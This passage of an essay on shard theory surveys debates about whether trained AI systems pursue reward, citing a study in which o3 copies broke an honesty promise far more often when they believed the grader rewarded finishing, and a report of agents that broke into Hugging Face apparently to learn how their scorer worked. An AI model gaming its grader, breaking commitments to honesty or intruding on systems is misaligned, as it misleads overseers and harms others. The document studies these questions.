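Byrnes objected that programmers don't want a system that games its reward, and will keep changing the training until they get one that doesn't. Chan replied that the programmers would need some measure for judging the trained systems, so they would end up selecting for that measure as well. Turner thought this reply conflated two very different processes. Reward adjusts a network's weights throughout training, whereas a programmer who trains twelve networks and keeps the best one applies log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection. Turner thought that was far too little to produce a system that cares about the programmer's measure.

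Turner's main reply to Chan was that training changes a learner only in response to things it has done. He imagined that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, could get an enormous reward from a glitch by performing 300 specific actions in a row. Even with a 90% chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts, so the reward would never change the program, however large it was. He compared the selection argument to that of a gunsmith who has heard of natural selection but knows no biology, and who concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because a wolf with a rifle would do very well.

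Turner's other reply, which he illustrates with the red maze exit, was that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. One can object that some of these other aims, such as wanting people's approval until next year and cheese after that, are more complicated. But that objection depends on how networks learn, so selection alone no longer decides the question.

This second point also limits Chan's argument. If every task were scored correctly, doing the task would be rewarded just as consistently as pursuing reward. Pursuing reward has the advantage only where the scoring is flawed. Scoring often is flawed, and a language model can find a flaw without 300 lucky moves, because its training data includes text about grading and it can sometimes open the file that contains the tests. Turner's reply is therefore much stronger for a maze agent than for a language model.

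Turner never ruled out some pursuit of reward. In the discussion of Chan's essay, he gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they do so at least somewhat. He said he was confused about this and could easily change his mind.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Pursuing reward and pursuing whatever the reward is for usually lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training.

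They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that favours a compact way of building lists in code and users who favour a longer one. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described a model acting on this information, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly favoured, its beliefs about the grader were the likely cause.

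The researchers had to make the grader's preference conflict with somebody else's because their first attempts, with only one preference at a time, failed. In one, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style. Likewise, a model that follows the grader's preference might be guessing what users want, unless it has learned that users want the opposite.

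The team then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The model could finish one coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The documents told it either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse.

| Saved copy | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
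|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it. For the early copy, believing that the grader rewards finishing makes these odds about twice as high as believing that it rewards honesty. For the late copy, the same belief makes them about 68 times as high.

The result was similar for three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little over the same period when the documents instead set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. The team also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original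 model.

The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The other documents, about a grader that rewards honesty, brought the rate down to 9%. The copy had probably already assumed that finishing the task was what counted, which is a reasonable thing to learn from training on tasks it had to finish.

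Højmark and colleagues also gather evidence from other companies' models. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation evidently helped it score well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer in their test worked.

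### A goal, a habit or a means

The o3 results rule out the simplest kind of habit. A model that had only learned to finish every task would have broken its promise equally often whatever it believed about the grader. The late copy acted on a belief it had just acquired, so it must have had some general tendency to do what it thinks the grader rewards.

A model with such a tendency may not want reward for its own sake. It might please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other aims, and the method of Højmark and colleagues deliberately counts both kinds of motive. Or the model may have learned to find out what earns a high score in tasks that resemble its training, without caring about scores elsewhere. The researchers expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model could reason about graders when it writes code, but rely on what usually satisfies users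 when it chats.

This last reading fits the evidence best so far, though nobody has tested it properly. If it is right, reinforcement has given these models something like a shard that steers toward the grader's approval. The formation claim allows for this. Leo came to respond to the prospect of reward because he was predicting reward when it arrived, and a model that thinks about its grader before most of its successes is in the same position. But the reading would count against Turner's expectation that such motives will usually be minor.

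The agents' behaviour in July is weaker evidence. Anyone who has to pass a test has a reason to learn how the scoring works, whether passing is their final aim, a means to another aim or just what they habitually do in tests. Nobody has traced the behaviour to particular rewards either, so the incident doesn't yet show which of these three explanations is correct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment.

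Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer suggests a better test. Researchers could repeatedly offer a model a choice between getting the score without doing the task and doing the task without getting the score. They would need to do this not only when it writes code but also when it gives advice about a divorce or helps a child with a poem. If it chose the score everywhere, Chan would be right about that model. If it chose the score only in situations like those in its training, its concern for reward would be one part among others, active only in certain contexts.

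Such tests can fail if models recognise them. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sides with users because it predicts that graders will reward that. To avoid this problem, they changed the models' beliefs through training rather than just stating the grader's preferences in the instructions.

A pluralist view of the mind as a set of bargaining parts can include a part that wants high scores, but it doesn't explain why that part would grow in one training run and not in another. The formation claim offers an explanation, which researchers could test with a fixed set of recorded attempts at coding problems. In half of the attempts, the model would read the grading script before writing its program. One group of models would be rewarded according to the script, flaws included, so that reading it led to higher reward. A second group would train on the same attempts, but their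 reward would depend only on whether the program worked.

The formation claim predicts that the first group will care more about graders afterward, including in new tasks. As with the recorded maze runs, similarity alone gives no reason to expect a difference. If the groups turned out equally concerned with graders, credit assignment would not have produced the concern. Chan's view would gain support if models whose training was broad enough came to prefer the score to the task in every setting, whatever they had been thinking about when they were rewarded. The formation claim would then hold only for models early in training.

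### How one part might take over

Shard theory itself partly predicts the second change, in which many parts become one goal. Chan listed among the theory's claims that the more agentic shards will gain control. An agentic shard pursues a particular goal strategically in every situation. For example, a concern for health might keep Pope and Turner's shopper out of the sweets aisle. His sweet shard would then stay inactive, so reward would never strengthen it.

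Chan illustrated the consequence with a toy model. Each shard has a number, and its chance of controlling the next action is proportional to e raised to that number. If the health shard and the sweet shard both start at 0, each controls half of his actions. If reinforcement then raises the health shard's number to 1, 2 and 3, the sweet shard's control falls to 27%, 12% and 5% of his actions, even though its own number stays at 0.

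This idea is familiar from Ainslie, whose interests also defend themselves in advance. Chan wasn't sure it would happen this way. He expected agents to become more coherent over time, but thought this might happen more through parts merging and settling their differences than through a seizure of power.

Some readers were unsure whether one shard eventually taking over would be an objection to shard theory or part of it. If that shard's aim came from reinforcement, the takeover is compatible with the formation claim, although the composition claim would describe less and less of the mind. The takeover would be an objection if the dominant aim did not come from reinforcement.

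### A bargain over diamonds

Turner described a more cooperative process in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about training an AI that makes diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values, and he says he made up the details and that many of them will turn out wrong. The AI starts with a network that has already learned what a diamond is from other data. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects. Then they give it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each.

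They also offer it gambles. It gets a negative reward for choosing two diamonds for certain, and a positive reward for choosing a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. This strengthens whatever in the network steers it toward more diamonds.

The result is a strong diamond shard, with separate parts that aim at acquiring diamonds, being near them and seeing them. Training also produces shards for gaining power, winning games, pleasing people and getting reward. At some point the AI becomes reflective, meaning it can predict how its own shards will affect what it does. Turner illustrates this with a person who wants pretzels only when he is near them. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past an open bag without eating any.

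Once the AI can make such predictions, it notices that its shards interfere with one another. For example, it may go to look at a few nearby diamonds and miss a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could still have looked at the others later, so a single policy would serve both aims better. Turner calls the resulting agreement a values handshake. The shards eventually turn into one stable utility function that is active in every situation.

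The reasoning is much the same as in Wentworth's second essay, where a committee with gaps in its preferences ends up with a dominated strategy. The reasoning doesn't depend on where the parts came from, because inborn drives or motives learned from stories would have just as much to gain from a bargain. Older pluralists could therefore have predicted the merger itself.

The wish to avoid waste also doesn't determine what the parts will agree on. In another exchange, Turner imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, and that daydreams about dogs when it should be working. Suppose it has ten hours, spends four on each and loses two to daydreams that help neither. If it stops daydreaming, it could give four hours to dogs and six to diamonds, six to dogs and four to diamonds, or anything in between, without leaving either motive worse off than before. To predict which division the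 agent will choose, shard theory needs an account of how much influence each shard has in the bargain, and Turner's story doesn't supply a general one.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to the diamond story in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He first objected that training centred on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. To make it think, the trainers would have to put it in situations where thinking helps, and rewards in those situations would also build goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the mazes and chess games in his story already require thought. He agreed that they would create other shards, but saw no reason they would replace the diamond shard.

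Soares also expected the AI to learn many values close to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for stones cut in a certain way. Turner granted that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this a primary way his story could fail. But he thought fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly prevent it.

The third objection is the most serious. According to Soares, what becomes of the shards depends very sensitively on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts once it begins to reflect. Someone who notices that she cares less about distant strangers than about people in front of her may decide to care more about the strangers, or decide that her concern for the people in front of her was excessive. Soares also mentions people who greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel slightly uneasy about it. Their enjoyment is stronger than their unease,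 but it may not survive reflection.

Turner replied that an AI whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would foresee that certain utility functions lead to no diamonds, so it would reject them. He accepted that a shard must be active while the AI is reflecting, as well as strong in everyday situations, or other shards may remove it. He thought the pleasure in mocking rivals would be vulnerable because it directly opposes kindness. A motive for making diamonds and one for making staples compete only for materials, so the AI could satisfy both by using different comets for each.

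His reply works only if the diamond shard is still in charge when the AI begins to reflect. One commenter doubted that it would be, and expected that a few shards closely connected to planning, such as an urge to do science or to seek power, would win. The commenter compared the other shards to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person may plan around without regarding ice cream as morally important.

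Another commenter suggested treating reflection as a situation like any other. Trainers could have the AI reflect, then reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. It would still be uncertain how much a shard formed in mazes becomes active during reflection. This is the most useful suggestion in the exchange for testing the formation claim, because it shifts the disagreement from an imagined future to how a particular reward affects reflection.

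### The missing middle

Ngo complained that Pope and Turner had neglected the most interesting problem, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Their essay compares most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium, and describes shards as just collections of smaller ones. Ngo objected to the word "just" and wanted a theory of how simple habits combine into larger parts that are increasingly directed at goals, as in Minsky's hierarchy. His example was ordinary concern for other people, which in some thinkers develops into a strict utilitarian aim of maximising everyone's welfare.

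Another critic thought that shard theory had moved the problem without solving it. Researchers already expected AI to begin as a set of crude habits and end as a rational agent, but didn't know what would happen in between. To the critic, shard theory left the same gap within each shard, which seems to begin as a crude habit and end as a negotiator with beliefs and desires. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He pointed to the diamond story as one attempt to fill it, and said he had been working on a more exact description of how a planner made of shards might reflect.

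The same gap makes it hard to explain why people want to be consistent. One forum writer observed that people don't like to change their minds every week about whom to marry or which career to follow, and that shard theory doesn't predict this without additional assumptions. Someone replied that people are bad at being consistent, and that they may have picked up the ideal from their culture because it is useful. Either way, the preference for consistency would need a history of reward before the formation claim could explain it, as would the preference for symmetry that Pope mentioned to Filan.

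### Coherent answers from larger models

If capable systems tend toward a single goal, their preferences should become more consistent as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

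One measure of consistency was how often a model's preferences formed a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so random answers would form a circle 25% of the time. The rate dropped sharply in larger models and was below 1% in the largest. Larger models also expressed more confident preferences.

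The researchers then tried to summarise each model's answers with a utility function. Each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation around it, with variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the bicycle has one of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. Functions of this kind fitted the answers of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models as they grow, and that the models aren't merely repeating opinions from their training data.

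In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found such answers less stable when they tested language models on survey questions about cultural values. The preferences the models expressed varied considerably with the format of the questions, and a model's answers on some issues poorly predicted its answers on others. Because they used different questions and measures, their results don't by themselves refute the low rate of circular preferences. But they give a reason to doubt that a ranking from one questionnaire describes a model's values in general.

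Even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't show that a model has only one part. The grid-world agents with separate hunger and thirst networks ranked every option by a single total at any given moment. Anyone who tested such an agent at only one level of hunger would have found a single utility function and missed the two networks.

Mazeika and colleagues asked all their questions in much the same way, but a context-activated part can be detected only by changing the context. They could ask for the same comparisons after the model has spent an hour fixing code, comforting someone, or negotiating the price of a car. If its ranking stayed the same, the many-parts description would be much less useful for that model. If the ranking shifted in the same way each time a situation recurred, larger models could have consistent preferences within each situation and still have several shards.

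### Whether the history survives the merger

Defenders of bargaining parts and defenders of the formation claim can both expect a capable agent to become more coherent, but they differ about what determines its final goal. In a model like Wentworth's, the final goal depends on the parts' goals and how much influence each part has, regardless of where these came from. If the formation claim extends to advanced learners, the final goal should depend on past reward, including which shards it strengthened while the agent was planning or reflecting.

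An experiment could use networks that learn to plan, like the Sokoban players, and reward them equally often for collecting stones and for watering plants. One group would be rewarded for stones after long tasks that require planning, and for plants after short tasks that don't. For another group, the trainers would reverse this. All the networks would then face new tasks in which hesitating between stones and plants reduces their reward, which should push them toward a single policy.

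If parts connected to planning prevail, as the commenter on Soares's reply expected, the first group should end up mostly collecting stones and the second mostly watering plants. A bargaining model that leaves out the parts' history would not predict this difference. A third and fourth group that learned the same moves by copying, without reward, would show how much of the difference came from practice alone. The formation claim would be weakened if both rewarded groups settled on the same goal, or if the goal varied only with the random seed. In either case, reward might still have formed the original parts, but it would not determine the finished agent's goal.
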